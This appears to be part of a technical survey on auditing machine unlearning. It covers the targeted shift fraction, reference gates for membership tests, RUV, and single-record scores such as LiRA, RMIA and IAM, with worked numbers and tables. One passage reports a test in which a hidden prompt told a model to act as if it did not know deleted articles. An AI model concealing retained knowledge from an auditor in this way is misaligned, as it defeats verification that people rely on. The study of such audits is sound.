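In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) trained models for all four combinations. They used two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and two text collections, ArxivMIA (abstracts of scientific papers) and BookMIA (passages from books). For each of three random seeds, they drew 1,000 records and used 200 as the forget set and the other 800 as the retain set. They fine-tuned each model for six passes over the records with QLoRA, a technique that freezes a compressed copy of the base model and trains a small set of added weights.

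Gulati and Wunder's reference model is fine-tuned with the same settings on only the 800 retained records. They call this exact retraining, although the base model may have seen the same texts earlier.

They also trained three controls for each seed:

- The *null refit* repeats the fine-tuning on all 1,000 records, to measure chance variation.
- The *routine update* trains the fine-tuned model further on 200 fresh records, to measure the effect of an update alone.
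- The third control applies the same update to the exactly retrained model. It measures how far an update moves the reference itself.

To put all these changes on one scale, Gulati and Wunder define the targeted shift fraction (TSF). Let $L(\theta; P)$ be the mean loss of model $\theta$ on a set of records $P$, averaged over tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model predicts one by one. For a fine-tuned model $\theta_{\text{ft}}$, an exactly retrained model $\theta_{\text{rt}}$ and a model under test $\theta_{\text{un}}$,

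$$\mathrm{TSF}(P) = \frac{L(\theta_{\text{un}}; P) - L(\theta_{\text{ft}}; P)}{L(\theta_{\text{rt}}; F) - L(\theta_{\text{ft}}; F)}$$

The denominator is the rise in forget-set loss that exact retraining causes. On the forget set, a TSF of 0 means the loss has not changed, and 1 means it has changed as much as it does under exact retraining. On the retain set, the TSF should be close to 0. Both sets use the same denominator because exact retraining may hardly change the loss on retained records, and dividing by a number near zero would give meaningless results.

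The table gives the mean TSF on the forget set, with the standard deviation across the three seeds.

| Model | Update | Deletion | ArxivMIA | BookMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | no | no | 0 by definition | 0 by definition |
| Null refit | no | no | 0.001 ± 0.014 | −0.008 ± 0.018 |
| Routine update | yes | no | 0.132 ± 0.009 | 0.063 ± 0.014 |
| Exact retraining | no | yes | 1 by definition | 1 by definition |
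| Exact retraining, then update | yes | yes | 0.911 ± 0.007 | 0.947 ± 0.006 |

The results of the null refits hardly changed, so chance variation explains little of the gap between the fine-tuned and retrained models. But these results are averages over 200 records, and the loss on a single fact can vary much more between training runs, as Yang and Yeung found when they rebuilt their references.

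The routine update deleted nothing, yet it produced 13% of a full deletion's loss change on ArxivMIA and 6% on BookMIA. The same update lowered the forget-set loss when applied to the retrained model. The deletion effect given the update is therefore $0.911 - 0.132 = 0.779$ on ArxivMIA and $0.947 - 0.063 = 0.884$ on BookMIA, compared with 1 for both without the update. The interactions are −0.221 and −0.116. On ArxivMIA, one round of training on 200 records reduced the measured effect of a correct deletion by more than a fifth, and many rounds of fine-tuning might reduce it further.

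A plausible reason is that the fresh records resembled the deleted ones. The fine-tuned model had learned the deleted abstracts in detail and lost some of that detail in further training. The retrained model had never been trained on them, so training on similar abstracts helped it predict them. Both changes make the two models more alike. Gulati and Wunder did not test this explanation.

For an auditor of a mixed release, the ordinary TSF has a weakness. It counts loss changes from the update as if they came from the deletion. A corrected version takes every term from a model that had the update. If $\theta_{\text{rel}}$ is the release, $\theta_{\text{ru}}$ the update-only model and $\theta_{\text{rt+ru}}$ the retrained model after the same update, the corrected fraction is

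$$\frac{L(\theta_{\text{rel}}; F) - L(\theta_{\text{ru}}; F)}{L(\theta_{\text{rt+ru}}; F) - L(\theta_{\text{ru}}; F)}$$

This fraction is 0 for an owner who only ran the update and 1 for an owner who retrained exactly and then ran the update. The 54% in the invented example is a fraction of this kind. Gulati and Wunder use their controls to interpret the results but do not adjust the TSF for the update.

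### The reference must pass first

Gulati and Wunder combine the TSF with a membership test. Their membership score for a record $z$ is the ratio $L(\theta; z) / L(\theta_0; z)$, where $\theta_0$ is the base model. Dividing by the base model's loss corrects for records that are easy or hard for any model. They then compute the AUC between the forget set and a comparison set that the fine-tuning never used.

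The usual target AUC of 0.5 is right only if the comparison records behave as the forgotten records would if the model had not been trained on them. Gulati and Wunder test this assumption before they judge any unlearning method. They run the membership test on the exactly retrained models and accept the comparison set only if the average AUC lies between 0.45 and 0.55, a check they call the reference gate. The retrained models were fine-tuned without the forget set, so an AUC outside that range means the test is faulty.

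| | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA | 0.474 ± 0.003 | 0.473 ± 0.027 |
| BookMIA | 0.122 ± 0.016 | 0.257 ± 0.023 |

ArxivMIA passed the gate with both models, but BookMIA failed it with both. An auditor who used the BookMIA test without the gate would have rejected a correct deletion.

The cause is probably the benchmark's labels. BookMIA labels its passages as likely or unlikely to have been in language models' pretraining data, and the two groups come from different books. Gulati and Wunder drew the forget and retain sets from the "likely" group and the comparison set from the "unlikely" group, so the test compared two populations of books as well as deleted and unseen records. When they replaced the comparison set for Qwen with 300 unused passages from the "likely" group, the AUC of the same retrained models moved from 0.257 to 0.523, which is within the accepted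 range.

A check on the base model would not have revealed the mismatch. Before any fine-tuning, the AUC was about 0.460 on BookMIA and 0.463 on ArxivMIA. The populations became distinguishable only after training on the retained passages. Those passages come from the same pool of books as the forgotten ones, so learning them may have helped the model with the forgotten passages more than with the comparison books.

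Gulati and Wunder devised the replacement after seeing the failure and tried it only on BookMIA with Qwen, so the result supports their explanation only for that case. The texts in the two collections also differ in length. Every scored BookMIA passage reached the 512-token limit, but only two to five of 1,300 ArxivMIA records did. The experiment cannot show how much this difference contributed.

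Mismatched records can also distort the results of ordinary membership tests. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built sets of members and non-members that matched in text quality, date and vocabulary, as far as each source allowed. They then replaced the matched members with randomly chosen ones and ran 14 membership tests on seven kinds of text. The AUC of every test changed significantly on at least three of the seven, and the largest change was 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised the AUC by 0.29 for a test based on average loss but lowered it by 0.31 for a test that also used the text's compressed size. An auditor therefore can't assume that mismatched records always make a deletion look worse or always make it look better.

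A membership test too weak to detect anything would also pass the gate, and existing tests can be nearly that weak. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took a checkpoint partway through a model's first pass over shuffled data and compared records the model had already trained on with records it hadn't yet reached, so that members and non-members came from the same distribution. On models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, six published membership tests had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. All six would have passed the gate and then indicated a successful deletion when nothing had been deleted. Fine-tuned records are usually easier to detect than pretraining records, but the gate still doesn't replace testing the records before they are deleted.

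### What a model must do to pass

Once the comparison set has passed the gate, Gulati and Wunder apply four conditions to each model.

| Condition | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Membership | AUC between 0.45 and 0.55 |
| Targeted shift | TSF of at least 0.50 on the forget set, and between −0.20 and 0.20 on the retain set |
| Utility | Perplexity at most 10% above the fine-tuned model's, on both retained and held-out records |
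| Valid run | No infinite or undefined loss, and no batch loss above 20 |

Perplexity is $e$ raised to the mean loss, so a 10% increase in perplexity means the loss rises by about 0.095. The shift condition also requires that exact retraining change the forget-set loss by at least 0.001, because the TSF is unreliable when its denominator is smaller than that.

A single model must meet all the conditions to pass. An unlearning setting passes if the models from all three seeds pass, fails if none do, and is otherwise inconclusive. Exact retraining met every condition for all three seeds on ArxivMIA with Llama. On BookMIA with Qwen, it met the shift and utility conditions, but the original membership test was invalid there, so no method could receive an overall verdict.

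The team tested three approximate unlearning methods, each for at most 100 training steps. The first alternated gradient ascent on the forget set with normal training on the retain set. The second combined NPO with training on the retain set. The third, SCRUB, trains a copy of the model to agree with the original on retained records and disagree with it on forgotten ones. The team ran these methods with a valid membership test only on ArxivMIA with Llama, where no tested configuration passed.

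With gradient ascent, weak settings changed the forget-set loss too little and strong ones damaged the model. On ArxivMIA, four of the seven strengths tested gave an average membership AUC in the accepted range. An auditor who checked only membership would have approved all four models, but they failed the utility condition because perplexity on retained records had risen by factors of about 13 to 49 million.

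A similar result appeared on BookMIA with Qwen after the team replaced the comparison set. A strong gradient-ascent setting reached an AUC of 0.501, closer to chance than exact retraining's 0.523. But the model collapsed on two of the three seeds and failed the utility condition on all three.

Averages over seeds can also be misleading. In a later, finer search, one gradient-ascent setting met the shift and utility thresholds on average, but only one of its three models met both, and none met the membership condition.

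These failures concern particular settings of three methods, tested on small models with a small set of added weights and three seeds. Results may differ for larger models or when all the weights are trained. Gulati and Wunder chose the thresholds after exploratory work, fixed them before the confirmatory runs, and describe them as engineering tolerances. Some are lenient. A TSF threshold of 0.50 allows half of the expected loss change to be missing, and on ArxivMIA a routine update alone supplied about a quarter of the required half. The forget-set TSF also has no upper limit, so only the other conditions can catch a method that pushes the loss far beyond the retrained model's.

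The reference model was retrained for only 150 steps, compared with 186 for the original fine-tuning, because it had fewer records to learn. Part of the difference between the two models may therefore come from the shorter training. The TSF uses this difference as its unit of measurement. Gulati and Wunder recommend that future work use a reference trained for the same number of steps as the original.

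### Finding the deleted records

An auditor who has both the old and the new model can also try to identify which records the owner deleted. Gulati and Wunder ranked training records by how much their loss differed between the fine-tuned model and the exactly retrained one. A second method compared the direction of each record's gradient with the direction in which the weights moved. Both methods separated deleted from retained records almost perfectly, with AUCs of at least 0.9936.

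When deletions are rare, even such accurate rankings produce many false alarms. If a fraction $\pi$ of the records were deleted, and the method flags a share $t$ of the deleted records and $f$ of the others, then the share of flagged records that really were deleted is

$$\mathrm{Precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1 - \pi) f}$$

If $t = 0.95$, $f = 0.01$ and there is one deleted record for every 100 others, precision is only 49%. Gulati and Wunder projected their own results to the same ratio and obtained precisions between 36.5% and 79.3%. These figures are for exact retraining with no update in between. In a mixed release, the new data would also change the losses, possibly by different amounts for different records, so the ranking would probably be less accurate.

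### An internal response tied to the forget set

The methods above rely mainly on a model's loss, which is computed from its outputs. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) argue for examining the model's internal activity, partly because an owner can alter the outputs without removing what the model has learned. Their method, Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV), compares how the old and new models process the same records. The auditor must be able to run both models and read their activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, but does not need the weights or training logs.

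RUV takes four measurements for each record:

- *Activation route shift* measures how far the set of active units has changed. It looks both at units with positive activation and at the 10% with the strongest activation.
- *Representation shift* is the cosine distance between the old and new activations. It is 0 if they point in the same direction.
- *Neighbourhood persistence gap* compares the record's ten nearest neighbours among a set of reference records in the two models. If five of the ten stay the same, the two lists share 5 of 15 distinct records, and the gap is $1 - 5/15 = 0.67$.
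- *Manifold rank drop* measures whether the record has become less typical of its class. It takes the record's similarity to its closest reference record with the same label, ranks it against the similarities found among the reference records, and subtracts the new rank from the old.

An ordinary update can change all four. To isolate the deletion, the auditor takes the same measurements on an equal number of retained records, matched by class when the request concerns individual records. Zhou and colleagues write each measurement as

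$$S(x) = c + b(x) + t(x) + \text{noise}$$

Here $c$ is drift common to all records, $b(x)$ is drift that depends on the record, and $t(x)$ is the response to the deletion, which is zero for retained records. Subtracting the average over the retained records from the average over the forget set cancels $c$ exactly. If $b(x)$ has the same average in both groups, the expected difference is the forget set's average response to the deletion.

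The auditor then has to decide whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. RUV shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" among the records 1,000 times and recomputes the four differences each time. It expresses each difference in standard deviations of its shuffled values and uses the second largest of the four as the score. The audit counts the deletion as confirmed if this score exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. Using the second largest means that at least two measurements must show the effect.

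Zhou and colleagues tested RUV on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and FaceScrub, a dataset of faces, using two exact unlearning methods and four approximate ones. RUV confirmed 98.9% of the deletions on average when the request covered whole classes, and 94.9% when it covered 10% of the individual images.

Further tests on CIFAR-10 are more relevant to a changing model. For requests covering individual images, RUV correctly rejected 94.7% of models that had only continued training on the full data, 93.7% of models that had unlearned a different set of images, and 92.9% of models that had trained further on the supposedly forgotten images. RUV's overall accuracy fell from 95.7% to 77.4% without the retained records as a control.

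The team also retrained models while leaving out only part of the data requested for deletion. The table shows how often RUV still confirmed that all of it had been removed.

| Share of the request carried out | Whole class | Individual images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| 75% | 84.2% | 64.7% |
| 100% | 99.6% | 96.1% |

RUV thus detects that the owner did something specific to the forget set, but it often accepts a deletion that skipped a quarter of the records. The reported accuracy for approximate methods also calls for caution, because the evaluation counts every run of an unlearning method as a deletion that RUV should confirm, without first establishing that the method removed the data's influence. RUV confirmed about 95% of SCRUB's deletions of individual images, whereas no SCRUB configuration passed Gulati and Wunder's audit. The models and data differ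 too much to compare these results directly, but the audits also have different standards. Gulati and Wunder require a minimum amount of movement towards a retrained model.

RUV is less accurate on small requests. Its accuracy fell to 80.6% when the request covered 500 CIFAR-10 images, or 1% of the total. Zhou and colleagues report no results for a single person's record, where a test that relies on group averages would have little data to average.

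The experiments do not include a mixed release, and the drift control continued training on the same data, so it shows little about an update that brings in new records. Retained records can replace a missing update-only model only if the update affects them as much as it affects the forget set. If an update raises the loss by 0.15 on the forget set and by 0.05 on the retained records, an owner who deleted nothing will still show a difference of 0.10. Internal measurements have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues drew their requests for individual images at random within each class, which makes equal drift likely. Real requests may instead cover records from one customer or one recent update, and Feng and colleagues' results suggest that such records could drift differently from the rest. Choosing retained controls from the same source and the same round of training reduces this risk. If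 an auditor can have the update rerun without the deletion, they can measure the drift on the forget set directly.

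## How do audits score whether a single record has been removed?

An audit of a single record can't average over a group the way RUV does, so it needs a score computed for that record alone. Most such scores start from the probability the model assigns to the record's correct label, and differ in what they compare it with.

Suppose an OUT model, which never trained on a certain picture, gives the picture's correct label a probability of 0.60. The original model, which did train on it, gives 0.99. After the owner tries to remove the picture's influence, the unlearned model gives 0.90.

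### What each score compares

A loss-threshold audit compares the record's loss with one cut-off for all records. Suppose the auditor sets the cut-off at 0.05 because only 5% of non-members have a lower loss. The unlearned model's loss on the picture is 0.11, which is above the cut-off, so the picture counts as removed. This method needs one query and no other model, but it doesn't account for how easy or hard each picture is.

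LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, corrects for difficulty with shadow models. It first rescales the probability $p$ to $\phi = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which gives 0.41 for the OUT model, 4.60 for the original and 2.20 for the unlearned model. It then fits one normal distribution to the values from IN models and another to those from OUT models. The online score is the ratio of the two densities at the audited model's value:

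$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

If both standard deviations are 1, $\Lambda$ is 0.28, so a value of 2.20 is about 3.6 times as likely to come from an OUT model as from an IN model. The offline version measures only how unusual the value would be for an OUT model. A value of 2.20 is higher than 96% of the OUT distribution, which suggests membership. The two versions give opposite results because the picture is partly removed, and neither was designed for that case.

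RMIA, a later attack, adds a comparison with other records from the same population. It divides the audited model's probability for the record by the average probability $\bar p$ from reference models. It then does the same for many population records $z$ and reports how often the audited record's ratio is larger by at least a factor $\gamma$:

$$\text{score}(x) = \Pr_z\left[\frac{p(x)/\bar p(x)}{p(z)/\bar p(z)} \ge \gamma\right]$$

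With the OUT model as the only reference, the picture's ratio is $0.90/0.60 = 1.5$. If 85% of population records have ratios below 1.5 and $\gamma$ is 1, the score is about 0.85. Using the population records requires extra queries but no extra training.

In UnLeak, the auditor trains a shadow model, then removes some of its records to produce a second, unlearned shadow model. The auditor runs records through both and trains a classifier to predict from the differences in output whether a record was deleted. The auditor then applies this classifier to the owner's original and unlearned models. It works best if the shadow models, and the method used for unlearning, resemble the owner's.

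A simpler comparison subtracts one model's rescaled value from the other's. For the picture, the change is $2.20 - 4.60 = -2.40$. Privacy researchers developed this score to attack models that receive updates. A large fall does not show that the removal is complete. If a record's probability drops from 0.9999 to 0.99, the change is −4.6, nearly twice as large, but the model still fits the record closely.

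| Score | Models needed besides the audited one | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | None | One query per record |
| LiRA, offline | OUT models, 128 in the full attack | Training the OUT models |
| LiRA, online | IN and OUT models, 256 in the full attack | Training both, possibly again for new records |
| RMIA | A few reference models | Training them, plus queries on population records |
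| UnLeak | The original model and pairs of shadow models | Training the pairs and a classifier |
| Scaled difference | The original model | Two queries per record |
| IAM (described below) | One OUT model and, in the online version, the original | Training the OUT model once |

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, timed several of these methods on CIFAR-100. Training one shadow model took 41 minutes, and running a model over the data took 45 seconds. Computing any of the scores from those outputs took less than six seconds. Eight shadow models would therefore take about five and a half hours to train one after another, and 256 would take a week. An owner can reuse OUT models for later requests, but Wang and colleagues point out that training even one may take more compute than the exact unlearning it is meant to check.

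### Interpolated Approximate Measurement

Wang and colleagues designed Interpolated Approximate Measurement (IAM) for records that a method may have removed only partly. IAM places the audited model on a scale between an OUT model, which can only generalise to the record, and the original model, which has fitted it.

IAM first turns each model's probability for the correct label into a response:

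$$r = -\log(-\log p)$$

The inner part, $-\log p$, is the loss. The second logarithm spreads out losses close to zero, where most of a well-trained model's training records fall. In the example, the responses are 0.67 for the OUT model, 4.60 for the original and 2.25 for the unlearned model. The unlearned model is 77% of the way from the OUT model to the original in probability, but only 40% in response.

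Next, IAM interpolates between the OUT response $r_{\text{out}}$ and the original response $r_{\text{orig}}$ at $m$ points:

$$r_i = \frac{m-i}{m-1}\,r_{\text{out}} + \frac{i-1}{m-1}\,r_{\text{orig}}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, m$$

If there are several OUT models, each gives its own response at each point, or level, along the line that starts from it. Every line ends at the original model's response, so the responses at the last level have no spread, and IAM leaves that level out.

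At each remaining level, IAM fits a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with a longer tail on the right. From the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the responses it computes $\beta_i = \sigma_i\sqrt{6}/\pi$ and $\alpha_i = \mu_i - 0.5772\,\beta_i$. The probability that a response from that level lies below the audited model's response $r'$ is then

$$q_i = \exp\left(-e^{-(r' - \alpha_i)/\beta_i}\right)$$

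The final score is a weighted average of these probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m-1} i\,q_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{m-1} i}$$

The higher levels get more weight because even a model trained without the record will exceed the lowest level, a typical OUT response, about half the time.

With three interpolation points, the example uses two levels. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 at both.

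| Level | Mean response | Probability $q_i$ for $r' = 2.25$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.929 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 0.398 | 2 |

The score is $(0.929 + 2 \times 0.398)/3 \approx 0.575$. In principle, 0 means the model relies only on generalisation and 1 means it still fits the record fully, so the owner seems to have only partly removed the picture. The score is neither the probability that the picture was in the training data nor the share of its influence that remains.

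The size of the score also depends on the settings. With three points, a correctly retrained model that gives the picture 0.60 scores 0.19 and the original model scores 0.97, so the unlearned model's 0.575 is about halfway between them. With 100 points and the same spread, the retrained, unlearned and original models would score about 0.03, 0.23 and 0.85, which puts the unlearned model only a quarter of the way from the retrained score to the original. An auditor should therefore score some retained records, and some that a retrained model has certainly not seen, before interpreting a single score.

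### The bounded and offline versions

The plain response grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. Between probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.999999 it rises from 9.2 to 13.8, although the difference hardly matters. Wang and colleagues therefore use a bounded response:

$$\tilde r = -\log\left(\varepsilon_1 - \log(p + \varepsilon_2)\right)$$

The typical settings are $\varepsilon_1 = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 0.00001$, which keep every response between about −2.4 and 4.6. In the worked case, this lowers the original model's response from 4.60 to 3.91 but the unlearned model's only from 2.25 to 2.16, and the score rises to about 0.65. In one test on a picture that was already easy for OUT models, a model with a probability of 0.99 scored 0.31 under the plain version with 128 OUT models and 0.67 under the bounded version with a single OUT model.

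The bound also helps make up for the lack of shadow models. One OUT model gives one response per record, so an auditor cannot measure how much responses to that record vary between models. IAM instead uses how much one model's responses vary across records. Wang and colleagues justify this by proving that both variances have the same upper limit. The two can still differ, and with the usual settings the limit allows a standard deviation of up to about 3.5, so the support for the substitution comes mostly from the tests.

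The offline version of IAM doesn't need the original model. It replaces that model's response with the average response of the OUT models to their own training data, which shows how a model typically responds to a record it was trained on. This can be useful when the owner has discarded the original model or an update has changed it.

### Tests on exactly retrained models

Wang and colleagues tested these scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CINIC-10 and Purchase, a collection of anonymised customer purchases. They trained a classifier on each, then retrained it without 500 randomly chosen records, and repeated this with ten different sets. Every method that needed shadow models used a single OUT model, and the online versions used the original classifier as the IN model. The table gives the AUC for separating retained records from deleted ones.

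| Score | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 | CIFAR-10 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.805 | 0.682 | 0.632 | 0.521 |
| Scaled difference | 0.626 | 0.567 | 0.553 | 0.531 |
| UnLeak | 0.847 | 0.638 | 0.634 | 0.596 |
| LiRA, offline | 0.777 | 0.587 | 0.540 | 0.512 |
| LiRA, online | 0.879 | 0.685 | 0.634 | 0.544 |
| RMIA, offline | 0.866 | 0.684 | 0.643 | 0.530 |
| RMIA, online | 0.874 | 0.672 | 0.641 | 0.572 |
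| IAM, offline | 0.904 | 0.712 | 0.670 | 0.567 |
| IAM, online | 0.909 | 0.710 | 0.671 | 0.605 |
| Classifier's accuracy on new records | 72% | 86% | 94% | 95% |

IAM had the highest AUC on all four datasets, but AUC varied more across datasets than across scoring methods. On CIFAR-10, even IAM ranked a deleted image above a retained one about a third of the time, so its score for a single image is weak evidence of whether that image was removed.

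The last row of the table accounts for most of the differences between datasets. As in Carlini and colleagues' tests, a model that does well on new records is harder to audit. Correctly deleted images are new to the model, and the CIFAR-10 classifier still gets about 94% of them right, compared with about 72% for the CIFAR-100 classifier.

Datasets also mix easy and hard records. Wang and colleagues trained 128 OUT models on CIFAR-100 and measured the average probability these models gave to the correct label for each of 30,000 images they had not trained on. This average was below 0.1 for 21% of the images and at least 0.9 for 27.5%. The images at 0.9 or above have low memorisation scores, so deleting them leaves little for an audit to detect.

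On CIFAR-100, IAM with one shadow model had a higher AUC than LiRA and RMIA with over 100, and adding more shadow models barely improved IAM's AUC. Its lead came partly from fitting a Gumbel distribution, which gave an AUC of 0.912. With a normal distribution, its AUC was 0.880, close to online LiRA's 0.879.

However, an auditor who accuses an owner over one record needs a low false positive rate more than a good average ranking. Wang and colleagues ran a separate membership attack with 254 shadow models, half of them IN models. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, IAM detected 6.6% of CIFAR-100 members, compared with 10.4% for LiRA and 12.0% for RMIA. IAM ranks all the records well with little compute, but when plenty of compute is available, RMIA is better at finding the few records about which an auditor can be nearly certain.

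### Under-unlearning and over-unlearning

An approximate method can leave a record at any point between fitted and forgotten, so Wang and colleagues define two kinds of failure. Under-unlearning leaves some of a deleted record's influence in the model. Over-unlearning weakens the model's fit to a record it should have kept. Both can happen at once because they affect different records.

To test whether scores follow partial removal, the team built models with known amounts of it. They trained ten OUT models further on the original model's data until each matched the original's accuracy, saving 20 checkpoints along the way. Every training record got a true score of $i/20$ at checkpoint $i$. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each method's scores and these true scores, which is 1 if both rank the records in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

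| Score | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 | CIFAR-10 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.440 | 0.141 | 0.053 | 0.015 |
| UnLeak | 0.672 | 0.559 | 0.430 | 0.226 |
| LiRA, online | 0.637 | 0.452 | 0.247 | 0.194 |
| RMIA, online | 0.405 | −0.075 | −0.359 | 0.207 |
| IAM, online | 0.713 | 0.647 | 0.480 | 0.259 |

RMIA separated fully retained from fully deleted CIFAR-10 images about as well as the other methods, but tended to rank partly learned images in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a few extremely high scores, which work for records the model has fitted completely but not for those it has partly learned.

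The test somewhat favours IAM because the true scores come from the path between an OUT model and the original model, which is the path IAM imitates. The test also gives every record the same true score at a checkpoint, although a model learns easy records sooner. It measures records as a model learns them, and an unlearning method may remove their influence along a different path.

The team then used IAM to judge how well seven approximate methods removed a whole class of images. The scores below, for four of the methods, are averages over 100 runs. Fisher forgetting adds noise to the weights while sparing those needed for the retained records. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set.

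| Method | CIFAR-100, retained | CIFAR-100, deleted | CINIC-10, retained | CINIC-10, deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact retraining | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| SSD | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Fisher forgetting | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

Wang and colleagues call a deleted group under-unlearned if its score exceeds 0.1. They call retained records over-unlearned if their score falls below 1.5 minus the model's test accuracy, a limit of 0.78 on CIFAR-100. They chose 1.5 from seven candidates because it worked best on exactly retrained models, and they offer no theory for it. By these limits, five of the seven methods under-unlearned on CIFAR-100. On Purchase, L-Codec both under-unlearned and over-unlearned, with average scores of 0.54 for deleted records and 0.35 for retained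 ones. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) reports tests in which most approximate methods protected the privacy of neither the deleted nor the retained records well enough.

### A test on a language model

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on BBC news articles published after its release. They then retrained it without a random third of the articles. The only shadow model was CroissantLLM, which has 1.3 billion weights, a different design and different training data.

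For texts, IAM uses the inverse of the perplexity as the probability $p$. This value is often between 0.03 and 0.1 for training texts and lower for unseen texts. At such low values, the response $-\log(-\log p)$ changes slowly, so IAM substitutes $1 - p$ for $p$ and subtracts the final score from 1. For probabilities of 0.03 and 0.1, the substitution roughly triples the gap between the responses, from 0.42 to 1.24.

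IAM's AUC was 0.936, compared with 0.930 for LiRA, 0.928 for RMIA and 0.875 for the plain loss. A classifier given only the words in the articles reached 0.541, so differences in topic cannot explain these results. IAM and RMIA performed almost equally on partly trained models, with rank correlations of 0.509 and 0.508.

In another test, a hidden prompt told the original model to act as if it did not know the articles. IAM gave the supposedly deleted articles an average score of 0.90, correctly indicating that the model still held them. But articles that exact retraining had removed averaged 0.33, well above the limit of 0.1 used for images. An auditor who applied that limit to this model would reject a correct deletion.

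### Fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch

Records that arrive in an update enter the model through fine-tuning, which can leave a fainter trace than training from scratch. In *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained one image classifier on CIFAR-100 from random weights and fine-tuned another that had been pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. They did the same for CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of correct membership guesses on equal numbers of members and non-members, so chance is 50%. The auditor knew the true memberships when setting the thresholds.

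| Attack | CIFAR-100, from scratch | CIFAR-100, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 74.5% | 59.9% | 57.6% | 58.1% |
| RMIA | 72.8% | 65.9% | 58.1% | 56.6% |
| Confidence threshold for each class | 82.2% | 58.2% | 60.2% | 51.2% |
| Quantile attack | 81.1% | 72.6% | 60.1% | 58.7% |

Every attack was less accurate on the fine-tuned CIFAR-100 model, and the confidence-threshold attack went from most accurate to least accurate. Of the three strongest attacks on that dataset, the quantile attack lost the least accuracy. It trains a regression model on non-members to predict how an unseen record should score, then uses that prediction to set a separate threshold for each record.

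Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker signals to the smaller steps used in fine-tuning. Better generalisation is another likely cause. The fine-tuned CIFAR-100 model was 81% accurate on new images, compared with 62% for the one trained from scratch, so its gap between training and test accuracy was only half as large. Across the study's datasets and designs, attacks were generally more accurate when this gap was wider. When the team gave 10% of the CIFAR-100 training images wrong labels, which a model can only memorise, the best attack's accuracy rose from 82% to 87%.

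These results are consistent with the evidence that fine-tuned records in language models are easier to detect than pretraining records. A language model may process a pretraining text only once, whereas the classifiers trained from scratch processed their images many times.

The choice of attack can also change which unlearning method looks better. Chen and colleagues calibrated each attack on a retrained model and applied it to models from two unlearning methods, SalUn and SFRon. SalUn scored closer to retraining under some attacks, and SFRon did under others. In a second test, they checked whether each attack classified the same deleted images as members of the original model and non-members of the retrained one. With 10% of the images deleted, LiRA classified 97% of them as members before retraining but only 31% as non-members afterwards. An auditor using LiRA with the same threshold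 would have reported a failed deletion for more than two-thirds of the images.

### Audits without shadow models

Sun and colleagues avoid shadow models by estimating how many records in a group look forgotten. Their method, Statistical Membership Inference (SMI), takes the internal activations that a model produces for members, for non-members and for the forget set. It then treats the forget set as a mixture of the other two:

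$$\mathcal{F}_u \approx (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{F}_m + \rho\,\mathcal{F}_n$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_u$, $\mathcal{F}_m$ and $\mathcal{F}_n$ are the distributions of activations for the forget set, members and non-members, and $\rho$ is the share of the forget set that resembles non-members. If one activation averages 4 for members, 1 for non-members and 1.6 for the forget set, then $\rho = (4 - 1.6)/(4 - 1) = 0.8$. Real models have many activations, so SMI finds the $\rho$ for which a mixture of members and non-members best matches the forget set's variances and covariances. A variant, SMI-M, compares the distributions using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two sets of activations are. Both methods repeat the estimate on random resamples of the forget set to show how much it varies.

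The table gives the share of records that each method classed as removed after exact retraining without them. The correct answer is always 100%.

| Model and deletion | SMI-M | LiRA | IAM | RMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 5% of CIFAR-100 | 89.8% | 86.6% | 89.4% | 67.2% |
| ResNet-50, 10% of CIFAR-100 | 94.0% | 87.4% | 65.0% | 60.7% |
| Vision transformer, 10% of CINIC-10 | 93.6% | 83.5% | 41.0% | 15.3% |

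SMI-M took 4.3 seconds after one 45-second run of the model. Its accuracy is harder to judge because this comparison contains only complete deletions, so a method that called every record removed would have scored 100%. SMI-M's estimate also depends on the width of its kernel. On 5% of CIFAR-100, the estimate was 89.8% at the standard width, 77.7% at half that width and 24.4% at a quarter.

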